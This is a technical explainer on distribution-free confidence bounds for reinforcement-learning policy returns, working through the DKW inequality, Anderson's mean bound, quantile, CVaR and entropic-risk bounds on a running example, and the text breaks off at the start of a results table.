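# Distribution-free confidence bounds on the returns of reinforcement-learning policies

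## Returns, distributions and confidence statements

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Before people use a trained policy in a car or a warehouse, they want to know how much reward it will collect. They usually estimate this by running the policy a number of times and averaging the results, but with limited data the average can easily be too high. A distribution-free confidence bound is a more cautious estimate computed from the same runs. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, it does not exceed the true average, whatever the shape of the distribution behind the runs.

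### Why a fixed policy has varying returns

In the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) explain the vocabulary with the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. In each period the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery may drain it completely, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

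Suppose a working shift has eight such periods and the robot can pick up at most two cans in each. Its policy is to search when the battery is high and to toss a coin to choose between searching and recharging when the battery is low. One shift is an episode, a complete run of the policy from start to end. The return, written G, is the total reward of the episode. For example, a shift with nine cans and one rescue has a return of 9 − 3 = 6. Many authors discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ below 1. The bounds work the same way with or without discounting.

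The robot's returns differ from shift to shift even though its policy stays the same. Some of the variation comes from the environment, since cans turn up in some periods and not in others, and the battery drains unpredictably. Some comes from the coin toss in the policy. The starting state also varies, because the night staff sometimes forget to plug the robot in and it starts the morning with a low battery. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) write these causes as a series of random draws: a first state from a starting distribution, each action from the policy, and each next state from the environment's transition function.

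The resulting distribution is a property of the policy in its environment. *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017) emphasises that it describes randomness in the interaction, not uncertainty about the environment. Training is another source of variation, since two training runs rarely produce the same policy, and *Moments Matter* (2026) describes the returns of freshly updated policies with a separate distribution. That variation does not arise here because the policy is fixed before testing.

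### The distribution function and its estimate

The distribution function F collects everything there is to know about how returns vary. For any threshold x,

F(x) = P(G ≤ x),

the probability that an episode has a return of at most x. Nobody can observe F directly. What a tester has is a list of returns G₁, …, Gₙ from n episodes, and from that list comes the empirical distribution function

F̂(x) = (number of returns that are at most x) / n.

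Suppose the robot's returns over five shifts, in increasing order, are −1, 3, 6, 11 and 11. The function F̂ is 0 below −1 and steps up at each observed return, to 1/5 at −1, 2/5 at 3, 3/5 at 6 and 1 at 11. The last step is twice as high as the others because two shifts had a return of 11. With only five episodes, the true F is probably quite different from F̂.

The running example is a policy whose returns lie between 0 and 1. A tester runs it for 100 episodes, of which 90 return 0.9 and 10 return 0.2. The F̂ of these returns has two steps, one of height 0.10 at 0.2 and one of height 0.90 at 0.9.

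Three summaries of the return distribution come up most often. The first is the mean, μ = E[G], which is the average return over infinitely many episodes. The sample average, 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.83, is a point estimate of the mean, that is, a single figure with no margin of error. No episode in the sample returned 0.83, which is one reason to report more than the mean.

The quantile Q(t) is the smallest return x for which F(x) ≥ t, meaning that at least a share t of episodes have a return of x or less. In the sample, the 10% quantile is 0.2 and the 11% quantile is 0.9, so a quantile can jump when the share changes by a single episode.

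Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is steadier. It is the average return over the worst share t of episodes,

CVaR(t) = (1/t) ∫₀ᵗ Q(u) du.

For the worst 10% of the sample it is 0.2. For the worst 20%, which takes in ten bad episodes and ten good ones, it is 0.55. (Finance texts often apply CVaR to losses, where high is bad. Here low is bad.)

### What 95% confidence means

Suppose the true distribution matches the sample exactly, so that each episode has a 10% chance of returning 0.2 and otherwise returns 0.9. The true mean is then 0.83. A second batch of 100 episodes might contain seven bad ones and a third batch thirteen, with averages of 0.851 and 0.809. By the binomial distribution, about 45% of batches have fewer than ten bad episodes. Their averages overstate the true mean, so a tester who reported the batch average as a guaranteed minimum for the mean would be wrong nearly half the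 time.

A lower confidence bound L is a figure computed from the episodes by a rule for which

P(L ≤ μ) ≥ 1 − δ,

whatever the true distribution, within the stated assumptions. Here δ is the failure probability, 0.05 for 95% confidence. The probability refers to the drawing of the episodes. L changes from batch to batch and μ does not.

This reading goes back to Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), which set out the theory of confidence intervals. Neyman illustrated the difference between the unknown and the random with the thousandth decimal of π, which he did not know but which no experiment could change. An unknown mean is likewise a constant. Once the tester has computed a bound from the data, say L = 0.7, the statement "μ is at least 0.7" is either true or false, and in Neyman's theory it has no probability between 0 and 1. The probability is that of the rule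 producing a true statement. Neyman compared the statistician to a casino owner, who has no control over how the gamblers bet but knows how often the bank will win in the long run.

He also pointed out that the long run can consist of different problems. A laboratory that computes 95% bounds for a thousand different policies, each from its own fresh episodes, can expect at most about 5% of those bounds to be false. The 5% applies to all the bounds it computes, including those for policies it later rejects. The share of false bounds can be larger among the policies it picks because their bounds were high.

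Neyman required the probability to equal the chosen level exactly, but distribution-free methods usually guarantee only that it is at least that level, because one rule has to serve for every distribution. A rule's coverage is the actual frequency with which its statements are true, and the rule is valid if its coverage never drops below 1 − δ. For returns between 0 and 1, a rule that always gives 0 as the lower bound is valid, with 100% coverage, but the bound is vacuous because it gives no information about the return. The aim is to raise L while keeping coverage at or above 1 − δ.

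A bound on F or on μ is also different from a prediction of the next return. If the mean in the running example is 0.83, the statement "the mean is at least 0.7" is true, but one episode in ten still returns 0.2. More episodes bring L closer to μ but do not change the spread of the returns. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the customary terms "aleatoric uncertainty" for the randomness of the outcomes and "epistemic uncertainty" for what the learner does not know about the environment. Statements about the next observation require other methods, such as the conformal prediction sets that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) construct in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* to contain it with a chosen probability. According to Schnitzer and colleagues, the choice between a guarantee on the mean and one on a single episode depends on the application.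 The long-run average matters for a warehouse robot that may slip occasionally, while a medical decision that happens once calls for a guarantee about the single episode.

### What "distribution-free" leaves to assume

Savage (1957), in *Nonparametric Statistics*, called a procedure distribution-free if its validity does not depend on the random variables "having a special form, such as Gaussian". This matters for returns because the two-step distribution of the running example is far from Gaussian, and we rarely have reason to expect Gaussian returns in real tasks. Distribution-free procedures still usually require two assumptions.

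One assumption is that the episodes are independent and identically distributed. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, describes episodic tasks in which each episode ends with a reset to a standard starting state or to a draw from a standard distribution of starting states, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. A simulator does this by construction, but trials in a real office may not. If the can-collecting robot began each shift with whatever charge the previous shift had left, a bad shift would make another bad shift more likely, and 100 shifts would carry less information than 100 independent ones. If the motors wore down or the policy kept learning during the test, the episodes would not be identically distributed.

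The other assumption is that every return lies in a known interval [a, b]. The interval has to come from the rules of the task. For the robot, a rescue ends with a full battery, and a search on a full battery never drains it completely, so eight periods allow at most four rescues and no return can fall below −12. Eight periods with two cans each give an upper limit of 16. The lowest return among the five observed shifts was −1, but setting a = −1 would be a mistake because the sample may not include the worst case.

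A distribution-free bound on the mean needs a known range for the returns, because a sample can miss rare returns that are bad enough to change the mean greatly. Suppose policy B behaves like the policy of the running example, A, except that one episode in 10,000, on average, ends with a return of −M. A test of B over 100 episodes misses the disaster with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰, about 99%, and the data then look exactly like data from A. The mean of B is roughly 0.83 − M/10,000, which is about −99 when M is one million and falls without limit as M grows.

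A valid 95% rule may give a lower bound above the mean of B in at most 5% of tests of B. Tests of A give the same data as the 99% of tests of B in which no disaster occurs, so the rule can do so in at most 0.05/0.99, or 5.05%, of tests of A. Because this holds for every M, the lower bound must be minus infinity in about 95% of the tests of a perfectly harmless policy. Running more episodes, even a million, doesn't help, because the imagined disaster can always be made rarer.

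Statisticians credit this result to a 1956 paper by Bahadur and Savage (Leonard Savage, not the author of the definition above), and *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) still cites it as the reason inference about a mean needs some structural restriction. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) gives a short proof using a variable that is almost always 0 and very rarely enormous. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), which deals with checking probabilistic systems by simulation, gives the mirror-image result that sampling cannot provide an upper bound on the expected value of a non-negative reward with no upper limit.

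A known range solves this problem by limiting how far an unseen event can lower the mean. An event with a 2.95% chance of occurring in each episode has a 5% chance of not occurring in 100 episodes. Such an event can lower the mean of policy A from 0.83 to 0.81 if the lowest possible return is 0, and to about −2.1 if the lowest possible return is −100. The data are the same in both cases, so a needlessly wide range can make the bound much looser.

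A lower bound on the mean needs only the lower limit a, and an upper bound needs only b. Limits on the variance or tails can replace the range, though for a new policy they are often harder to justify than a minimum reward. Bounds on F need no range, because an event with probability q changes F by at most q at any threshold, however bad the event is. Distribution-free statements about F and its quantiles therefore hold in cases where statements about the mean fail. CVaR averages the worst returns, so it needs a lower limit, as the mean does.

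### Two gaps behind the word "loose"

People often complain that distribution-free bounds are loose. They may be comparing the bound with the point estimate, or comparing a uniform bound, which holds at all thresholds at once, with a pointwise bound, which holds at one threshold fixed beforehand.

In the running example, 10% of the sampled episodes have a return of at most 0.2. An exact binomial calculation for this one threshold shows, with 95% confidence, that the true share F(0.2) is at most about 16%. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality gives a uniform bound, a band of constant width around F̂, and its one-sided form gives an upper bound of about 22% at the same threshold.

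The six points between 10% and 16% are there because the tester has seen only 100 episodes. Any valid bound must lie some distance from the estimate, and more episodes reduce that distance. The six points between 16% and 22% allow the tester to read the bound at every threshold at once, including 0.3, 0.5 and any threshold picked after looking at the data. Pointwise bounds do not allow this, because if each of several has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is generally higher than 5%.

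A tester who cares about only one threshold, chosen in advance, does not need the uniform bound and should not accept its extra width. The mean, however, depends on F at every threshold between a and b, so deriving a bound on it from bounds on F requires all of those bounds to hold simultaneously.

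## Drawing a confidence band around the distribution of returns

A tester who has n returns can draw F̂ and wants to know how far the true F may lie from it. For a uniform bound, what matters is the largest gap between the two, written sup |F̂ − F|, where sup (supremum) means the largest value over all thresholds x. The DKW inequality limits how often this largest gap is big:

P( sup |F̂(x) − F(x)| > ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

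The inequality holds for every n, every ε > 0 and every distribution function F, as long as the episodes are independent and identically distributed. Its right-hand side depends only on n and ε.

To get a band, the tester sets the right-hand side equal to the failure probability δ and solves for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

For 100 episodes and δ = 0.05, this gives √(3.689/200), or about 0.136. In at least 95% of batches of 100 episodes, F̂ stays within 0.136 of F at every threshold. The tester, who knows F̂ but not F, can therefore draw the curves F̂ − 0.136 and F̂ + 0.136 and state with 95% confidence that F lies between them.

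### The band for the 100-episode sample

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) draws such bands around the total reward of simulated systems. The procedure for a policy has six steps.

1. Choose δ and the number of episodes n before the first episode starts.
2. Run the n episodes independently and record every return, including those of episodes that crashed or ran out of time.
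3. Sort the returns from lowest to highest.
4. Draw F̂.
5. Compute ε and draw the curves F̂ − ε and F̂ + ε.
6. Clip the curves to the interval from 0 to 1. If the returns have a known range [a, b], also set both curves to 0 below a and to 1 from b upwards.

Clipping the band does not lower the confidence level, because F always lies between 0 and 1. The first step matters because a tester who redraws the band after every episode and stops when it looks good has many chances to get a misleading F̂. That tester needs one of the wider bands that are valid at every sample size.

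For the running example, with its 90 returns of 0.9 and 10 of 0.2, the band with ε = 0.136 is as follows.

| Threshold x | F̂(x) | Lower curve | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ≤ x < 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.136 |
| 0.2 ≤ x < 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.236 |
| 0.9 ≤ x < 1 | 1 | 0.864 | 1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper curve is at 0.236 just below 0.9, so at most 23.6% of the policy's episodes return less than 0.9, compared with 10% in the sample. The upper curve is still at 0.136 at a threshold of 0, so up to 13.6% of episodes could return 0, although no episode in the sample returned less than 0.2. The lower curve allows for up to 13.6% of episodes to return more than 0.9. The 95% confidence covers all of these statements together, an advantage that Budde and colleagues stress. Everything they derive from a band depends only on the band containing F, so they can report several quantities without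 dividing δ among them.

At 0.2 the lower curve is 0, which allows that returns of 0.2 or less might never occur, even though ten of the observed returns were that low. The band's constant width is larger than necessary where F is close to 0 or 1, and bands of varying width can be narrower there.

The size of the task has no effect on the band's width. The models that Budde and colleagues tested include one with 17 billion states and another with 4,244. With 100 simulations of each, both bands have a half-width of 0.136.

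### When one side is enough

A tester who worries about a policy wants to know how large F might be at low thresholds. Only the upper curve answers that question. The one-sided form of the inequality is

P( sup (F(x) − F̂(x)) > ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²),

and solving it for ε gives √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with 1/δ in place of 2/δ. For 100 episodes and δ = 0.05 the half-width falls from 0.136 to 0.122. The upper curve between 0.2 and 0.9 then falls from 23.6% to 22.2%.

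Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, proved the one-sided form on the condition that exp(−2nε²) is at most 1/2, that is, δ ≤ 1/2. The two-sided form doesn't need this condition, because when δ > 1/2 its right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality is trivially true. The condition doesn't matter in practice, since nobody asks for a guarantee with less than 50% confidence. *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removes it.

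One side of the band is enough for any claim that the policy is at least this good, such as a minimum for its mean return or a limit on the share of bad episodes. A tester who also wants to limit how good the policy can be, for example to show that it cannot meet a target, needs both sides. The tester has to choose which bounds to report before seeing the data. Someone who computes both one-sided curves at δ = 0.05 and then reports whichever looks more interesting may be wrong in up to 10% of cases, because the two curves together form the two-sided band for δ = 0.10.

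### Why the shape of the distribution does not matter

The same formula works for a policy with bell-shaped returns and for one that either succeeds or crashes, because the band bounds the height of the curve F. If the tester replaces each return with its height on F, those heights are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for every continuous distribution of returns.

Suppose F is continuous, and replace each return G by F(G), the share of episodes that do no better. A return at the 30% quantile becomes 0.3, so 30% of episodes have F(G) at most 0.3. The same holds for every other share, so F(G) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever F is. The replacement stretches or squeezes the horizontal axis of the graph but leaves all heights unchanged, so the largest gap between F̂ and F stays the same. This gap is now the largest gap between the empirical distribution function of n uniform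 random numbers and the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so its probability distribution depends only on n.

The argument for distributions with jumps runs in the opposite direction. MIT's *Empirical Distribution Functions, Kolmogorov–Smirnov Tests, and the Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Test* (2012), a set of lecture notes, starts from uniform random numbers U₁, …, Uₙ and produces the returns from them by G = Q(U), where Q is the quantile function. Writing Û for the empirical distribution function of the uniform numbers, one finds F̂(x) = Û(F(x)), and therefore

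sup |F̂(x) − F(x)| = sup |Û(F(x)) − F(x)| ≤ sup |Û(t) − t|,

where the last supremum runs over all t between 0 and 1. If F is continuous, F(x) passes through every t strictly between 0 and 1, and the two sides are equal. If F jumps, F(x) skips some values of t, and any large gaps at those values do no harm. Jumps can only make the largest gap smaller.

The running example shows how much smaller. If the true distribution again matches the sample, F takes only the values 0, 0.1 and 1. Where F is 0 or 1, the sample's distribution equals it exactly, so the band can fail only if the share of bad episodes in the batch differs from 10% by more than 13.6 percentage points. That requires at least 24 bad episodes out of 100, which the binomial distribution puts at about one batch in 25,000. For a policy with continuously distributed returns, the same band fails in about 4.5% of batches. The tester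 cannot claim the higher confidence from the sample alone, because 100 returns with only two values do not prove that the policy has no others. Still, when returns take few distinct values, the band usually fails far less often than its stated 95% confidence allows.

### Where the exponent comes from

At a single threshold the exponent is easy to derive. Let p = F(x). The number of returns that are at most x then has a binomial distribution, and a standard inequality due to Chernoff limits the chance that the observed share exceeds p by ε or more to exp(−n·h), with

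h = (p + ε)·ln((p + ε)/p) + (1 − p − ε)·ln((1 − p − ε)/(1 − p)).

Both h and its slope are 0 at ε = 0. The second derivative of h with respect to ε is 1/(q(1 − q)), where q = p + ε, which is at least 4 because q(1 − q) is at most 1/4. Integrating twice gives h ≥ 2ε², so the chance is at most exp(−2nε²). The 2 in the exponent comes from the middle of the distribution, where shares vary most from batch to batch.

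The hard part is covering all thresholds at once. A simple method is to bound the error of F̂ at a finite grid of heights. Because F̂ and F never decrease, this also limits the error between grid points. But the failure probabilities at the grid points add up, so each must be small. With the best choice of grid, this method gives a half-width of about 0.21 for 100 episodes at 95% confidence. The DKW inequality gives 0.136, exactly the half-width that the Chernoff argument gives for a two-sided bound at one threshold.

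The saving is possible because gaps at neighbouring thresholds are closely related. If F̂ is too high at one threshold, it is probably too high just beside it, so a bad batch tends to fail at many thresholds together. Adding up the separate failure probabilities counts such a batch once for each threshold where it fails.

The probability that the band fails on one side can be calculated exactly in the limit of large n. In the uniform case, the gap F̂ − F multiplied by √n behaves more and more like a Brownian bridge as n grows. A Brownian bridge is a path of Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, that starts at height 0 and is conditioned to return to 0 at time 1. The band fails on one side if this path reaches the height λ = ε√n.

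Consider a Brownian path that touches λ and ends at 0. Reflect everything after its first touch in the horizontal line at height λ. The reflected path is just as likely as the original and ends at 2λ. Conversely, every path that ends at 2λ must cross λ on the way, and reflecting it gives a path that ends at 0. The two kinds of path match up one to one, so the chance that a bridge reaches λ is the density of Brownian motion at 2λ divided by its density at 0. At time 1 the height has a standard normal distribution, with density proportional to exp(−z²/2), and the ratio is

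exp(−(2λ)²/2) = exp(−2λ²) = exp(−2nε²).

Allowing for failures in the other direction doubles this figure. This double-counts paths that reach both λ and −λ, but such paths are extremely rare at useful confidence levels. At the half-width for 95% confidence, the MIT notes give 0.05000041 for the doubled figure and 0.04999963 for the exact limit.

This limit also shows that the constants 1 and 2 in front of the exponentials are the best possible, since the inequality would fail for large n if they were any smaller. At finite n the bound is slightly loose. *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant* (Dudley, 2011) quotes Smirnov's 1944 approximation, which multiplies the limit by 1 − 2λ/(3√n) to get the one-sided probability. For 100 episodes and the 95% band, this factor is about 0.91, which accounts for the 4.5% mentioned above. The exact half-width for continuous returns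 would be 0.134 instead of 0.136, so a tester gains almost nothing by using tables of exact values instead of the simple formula.

### From Glivenko and Cantelli to Massart

The first results appeared in 1933 in an Italian actuarial journal that Francesco Cantelli edited. Valery Glivenko proved that, for continuous F, the largest gap between F̂ and F shrinks to 0 with probability 1 as the sample grows. Cantelli, who knew of Glivenko's work early, extended the theorem to every F. In the same journal and year, Andrey Kolmogorov found the limiting distribution of the gap multiplied by √n, for continuous F. The Glivenko–Cantelli theorem guarantees that F̂ approaches the true return distribution as the number of episodes grows, but it gives no half-width for 100 episodes. Kolmogorov's limit gives a half-width that is only approximately right at any finite n.

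Birnbaum and Tingey (1951), in *One-Sided Confidence Contours for Probability Distribution Functions*, derived an exact formula for the probability that a continuous F lies entirely below F̂ + ε. They tabulated half-widths for samples of 5 to 50 and found that at 50 these agreed closely with Smirnov's large-sample expression. The formula is a long sum that has to be recomputed for every n, which was laborious in 1951.

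Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956) proved the inequality as a lemma in *Asymptotic Minimax Character of the Sample Distribution Function*, and thought it "seems to be of interest per se". They used it to show that F̂ is, for large samples, a minimax estimator of F, meaning that no other estimator has a smaller worst-case expected error. The lemma's right-hand side was C·exp(−2nε²), with a constant C that they showed to exist but did not specify. That was enough for a theorem about large samples, but a tester cannot compute a band without a value for C. For 100 episodes, the half-width is 0.136 with C = 2 and would be 0.223 with C = 1,000.

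Two years later, Birnbaum and McCarty (1958), in *A Distribution-Free Upper Confidence Bound for Pr{Y < X}*, looked for the sample sizes that guarantee a one-sided bound of a given width and confidence. They conjectured that C can be 1 in the one-sided inequality. Massart proved this 32 years later under the condition δ ≤ 1/2 and obtained the two-sided constant 2 as a consequence.

Massart's proof compares the exact finite-sample probability, term by term, with the integral for the Brownian bridge. For samples of 38 or fewer, it relies on a computer calculation. When Dudley worked through the proof for a seminar in 2011, he found a mistake in the argument that a certain auxiliary function always increases. He computed the function at steps of 0.01 over the range the proof needs, and it increased throughout. Massart confirmed this with a plot, but at the time neither had a rigorous proof.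 Testers have little reason to worry about this gap, because the numerical evidence supports the claim and *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* has since established the stronger result without the restriction on δ.

### How many episodes a narrow band takes

The half-widths at 95% confidence are as follows.

| Episodes n | Two-sided ε | One-sided ε |
|---|---|---|
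| 50 | 0.192 | 0.173 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| 10,000 | 0.0136 | 0.0122 |

A tester who starts from the width solves the same equation for n, which gives n ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) for two sides and n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) for one. Again at 95% confidence, the numbers of episodes are:

| Target ε | Episodes, two-sided | Episodes, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 185 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 600 |
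| 0.025 | 2,952 | 2,397 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 14,979 |

Halving ε takes four times as many episodes, because n is proportional to 1/ε². This scaling comes from random sampling, so a better inequality cannot remove it. Suppose half of all episodes return less than some threshold. In 100 episodes, the number below the threshold typically differs from 50 by about 5, and in 400 episodes it typically differs from 200 by about 10. As a share of the episodes, the error falls from 5% to 2.5%. The error in the count grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, because the chance errors of separate episodes partly cancel.

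Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra episodes than narrowing the band, because the number of episodes required depends on δ only through a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence makes the permitted failure rate 50 times smaller but takes only about twice as many episodes at the same ε. Accepting a lower confidence level therefore narrows the band only slightly when the number of episodes is fixed. With 100 episodes, the half-width is still 0.122 at 90% confidence.

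Whether collecting this many episodes is practical depends on how long each one takes. A simulator that runs one episode per second needs about 12 minutes for 738 episodes and about five hours for 18,445. The can-collecting robot, at one shift a day, would need two years for 738 episodes and 50 years for 18,445.

The half-width ε also limits how low a bound the band can place on the probability of rare failures. Within the known range, the upper curve never falls below ε, even at returns lower than any observed. A tester using a one-sided band needs at least 14,979 episodes to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of episodes end in a disastrously low return, even if none of the tested episodes does.

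## Turning the band into bounds on the mean, quantiles and the worst outcomes

The band describes the whole distribution function, but a decision about a policy often depends on a single figure, such as its mean return or its average return over the worst tenth of episodes. To bound such a figure from below, the tester finds its smallest value among all distribution functions that fit inside the band. If the band contains the true F, the true figure cannot be lower than this minimum. The band contains F with probability at least 1 − δ, so the minimum is a lower confidence bound at the same level.

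### The worst distribution inside the band

Infinitely many functions fit inside the band, but for most figures of interest the worst one is its upper edge,

U(x) = min(1, F̂(x) + ε) for x ≥ a, and U(x) = 0 for x < a.

U never decreases and reaches 1 by b, so it is the distribution function of a hypothetical policy. For every x, this policy is at least as likely to return x or less as any policy whose distribution function lies within the band.

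One distribution stochastically dominates another if its distribution function is nowhere higher than the other's. Each of its quantiles is then at least as high as the same quantile of the other. Every distribution in the band dominates U, so any measure that never falls when quantiles rise is smallest at U. Budde and colleagues use this argument for means, quantiles, CVaR and entropic risk, which is explained below.

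The argument does not work for the standard deviation, which can rise or fall when returns improve. For the 100-episode sample, the two-sided band with ε = 0.136 contains a policy that always returns 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0. It also contains one that returns 0 in 13.6% of episodes, 0.2 in 10%, 0.9 in 62.8% and 1 in the remaining 13.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.36. Neither extreme lies along a single edge of the band, so finding the smallest and largest standard deviations takes a separate search.

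### Anderson's lower bound on the mean

The statistician T. W. Anderson published the band-based bound on the mean in 1969. It starts from a formula that expresses the mean through F. For each threshold x between a and b, count 1 if the return G is above x and 0 if it is not. Integrating these counts from a to b gives G − a, because the count is 1 exactly on the stretch from a to G. Taking expectations on both sides gives

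μ = a + ∫ₐᵇ (1 − F(x)) dx.

For returns between 0 and 1, the mean is thus the area above the curve F, which is how Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, draw it. Raising the curve to the upper edge of the band makes this area as small as the band allows:

L = a + ∫ₐᵇ max(0, 1 − F̂(x) − ε) dx.

The cut-off at zero is there because U never exceeds 1.

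In the running example, a is 0 and the one-sided half-width for 100 episodes at 95% confidence is 0.1224. The integrand is 0.8776 from 0 to 0.2, 0.7776 from 0.2 to 0.9, and 0 after that. The bound is 0.2 × 0.8776 + 0.7 × 0.7776 = 0.720, compared with a sample average of 0.83.

The tester can reach the same figure without an integral by taking the best 12.24% of the returns, replacing them with the lowest possible return and averaging again. Here the best returns are all 0.9 and the lowest possible return is 0, so the average falls by 0.1224 × 0.9 = 0.110. In a program it is easiest to sort the returns as G₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ G₍ₙ₎, let m be n(1 − ε) rounded down, and compute

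L = ε·a + (1/n)·(G₍₁₎ + … + G₍ₘ₎) + (1 − ε − m/n)·G₍ₘ₊₁₎.

For the sample, m is 87, so the 87 lowest returns keep their full weight, the 88th keeps about three quarters of it, and the twelve highest get none. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, give this formula for costs, where high values are bad, and note that it is equivalent to Anderson's bound.

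The title of Anderson's paper restricts the result to continuous distribution functions, but Massart's form of the DKW inequality also covers distributions with jumps, so the bound holds for the two-valued returns in the example. Anderson's bound is never looser than the better-known bound from Hoeffding's inequality. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (2026) still uses Anderson's bound as a baseline for new bounds.

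The bound is nevertheless very cautious. If the true distribution again matches the sample, the true mean is 0.83, but even a batch with no bad episodes would give a bound of only 0.8776 × 0.9 = 0.790. The 95% bound is therefore never wrong for this policy, because it allows for returns of 0 and the policy never returns less than 0.2. Even in the harder case of a policy that returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, the bound fails in only about 0.6% of batches of 100 episodes.

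Vincent and colleagues found similarly conservative bounds for simulated walking and swimming robots. They estimated the true values from 10,000 simulations, then computed each bound 1,000 times, using 100 new simulations each time. At their chosen confidence level of 80%, up to a fifth of the bounds could have been wrong. They report some wrong bounds for quantiles and failure probabilities, which they bounded with the binomial distribution, but none for the mean and CVaR, which they bounded with the DKW inequality.

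### Quantiles

The band's lower bound on the quantile Q(t) is the smallest return at which U reaches t. Since U is F̂ raised by ε, this is the sample quantile at t − ε. If t ≤ ε, the bound is the lowest possible return, a, because U already reaches t there.

The sample's 20% quantile is 0.9, but the lower bound on the true 20% quantile is the sample's quantile at 20 − 12.24 = 7.76%, which is 0.2. A small change in t can change the bound a lot. For the 23% quantile, the bound is the sample's quantile at 10.76%, which is just past the bad episodes and equals 0.9. The sample's 5% quantile is 0.2, but the lower bound on the true 5% quantile is 0, which is vacuous.

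Moving from t to t − ε costs little where neighbouring quantiles are nearly equal and a lot where they differ. The median of the sample is 0.9 and so is its lower bound, so the tester loses nothing at all. (A tester who needs only one quantile, chosen in advance, can get a tighter bound by counting ranks in the sorted sample.)

### CVaR and entropic risk

CVaR(t) is the average of the quantiles from 0 to t. Averaging their lower bounds gives, for t > ε,

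CVaR(t) ≥ (1/t)·( ε·a + ∫₀ᵗ⁻ᵉ Q̂(u) du ),

where Q̂ is the sample's quantile function and the upper limit of the integral is t − ε. With t = 1 this is Anderson's bound on the mean.

The worst 30 episodes of the sample have ten returns of 0.2 and twenty of 0.9, which average 0.667. In the worst 30% of the imaginary policy's episodes, 12.24 percentage points have a return of 0, 10 have 0.2 and 7.76 have 0.9, so the average is (0.020 + 0.070)/0.3 = 0.300.

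The gap between estimate and bound is so much larger for CVaR than for the mean because the returns moved to the lowest value all land among the worst episodes. About 12 of every 100 episodes now have a return of 0. In an average over all 100 they cost 0.110, but in an average over the worst 30 they cost 0.367. In general, the gap is

(ε/t) × (average of the sample's quantiles from t − ε to t, minus a).

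The factor ε/t is 0.12 for the mean, 0.41 for the worst 30% and 0.61 for the worst 20%. When t falls to ε, the factor reaches 1 and every return in the imaginary policy's tail is the lowest possible. The band allows this whatever returns were observed, so the bound on CVaR is vacuous for every t up to ε.

The bound is therefore vacuous unless there are enough episodes to bring ε below t. For the worst 10% at 95% confidence, that takes at least 150 episodes. If a policy returned 0.9 in each of 150 episodes, the lower bound on its CVaR for the worst 10% would still be less than 0.001. With 600 such episodes, the bound would be 0.45, half the estimated CVaR of 0.9.

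Entropic risk is a smoother way to give bad episodes more weight. Budde and colleagues define it as

ERisk(γ) = −(1/γ)·ln E[exp(−γG)], with γ > 0.

The entropic risk is close to the mean when γ is near 0, and it moves towards the policy's lowest possible return as γ grows. Higher returns make exp(−γG) smaller and the entropic risk higher, so the worst case is again U. With γ = 5, the sample value is 0.612 and the lower bound is 0.357. The imaginary policy's returns of 0 dominate the expectation because exp(−γG) is 1 for them and only 0.011 for a return of 0.9. Even if all 100 episodes had returned the maximum of 1, the lower bound would be at most 0.41.

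The table lists these bounds for the running example, along with those for 1,000 episodes in the same proportions, where ε is 0.0387.

| Quantity | Estimate | Lower bound, n = 100 | Lower bound, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.720 | 0.795 |
| Median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20% quantile | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5% quantile | 0.2 | 0 (vacuous) | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 0.667 | 0.300 | 0.551 |
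| CVaR, worst 20% | 0.55 | 0.078 | 0.376 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 0.2 | 0 (vacuous) | 0.123 |
| Entropic risk, γ = 5 | 0.612 | 0.357 | 0.493 |

All the bounds in one column hold simultaneously with 95% confidence because they come from the same band. This remains true if the tester chooses the share t for a quantile or CVaR after seeing the returns. Dividing δ among four separate bounds would increase ε from 0.122 to 0.148.

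### A model checker with CVaR

A statistical model checker is a program that estimates properties of a probabilistic system by simulating it. Budde and colleagues knew of none that went beyond probabilities and means, so they added quantiles and CVaR to the checker MODES, using two-sided DKW bands. The results below are for "coupon", their test system with 17 billion states, and CVaR again averages the lowest rewards.

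| Quantity | Estimate, 100 simulations | Interval | Estimate, 1,000 simulations | Interval |
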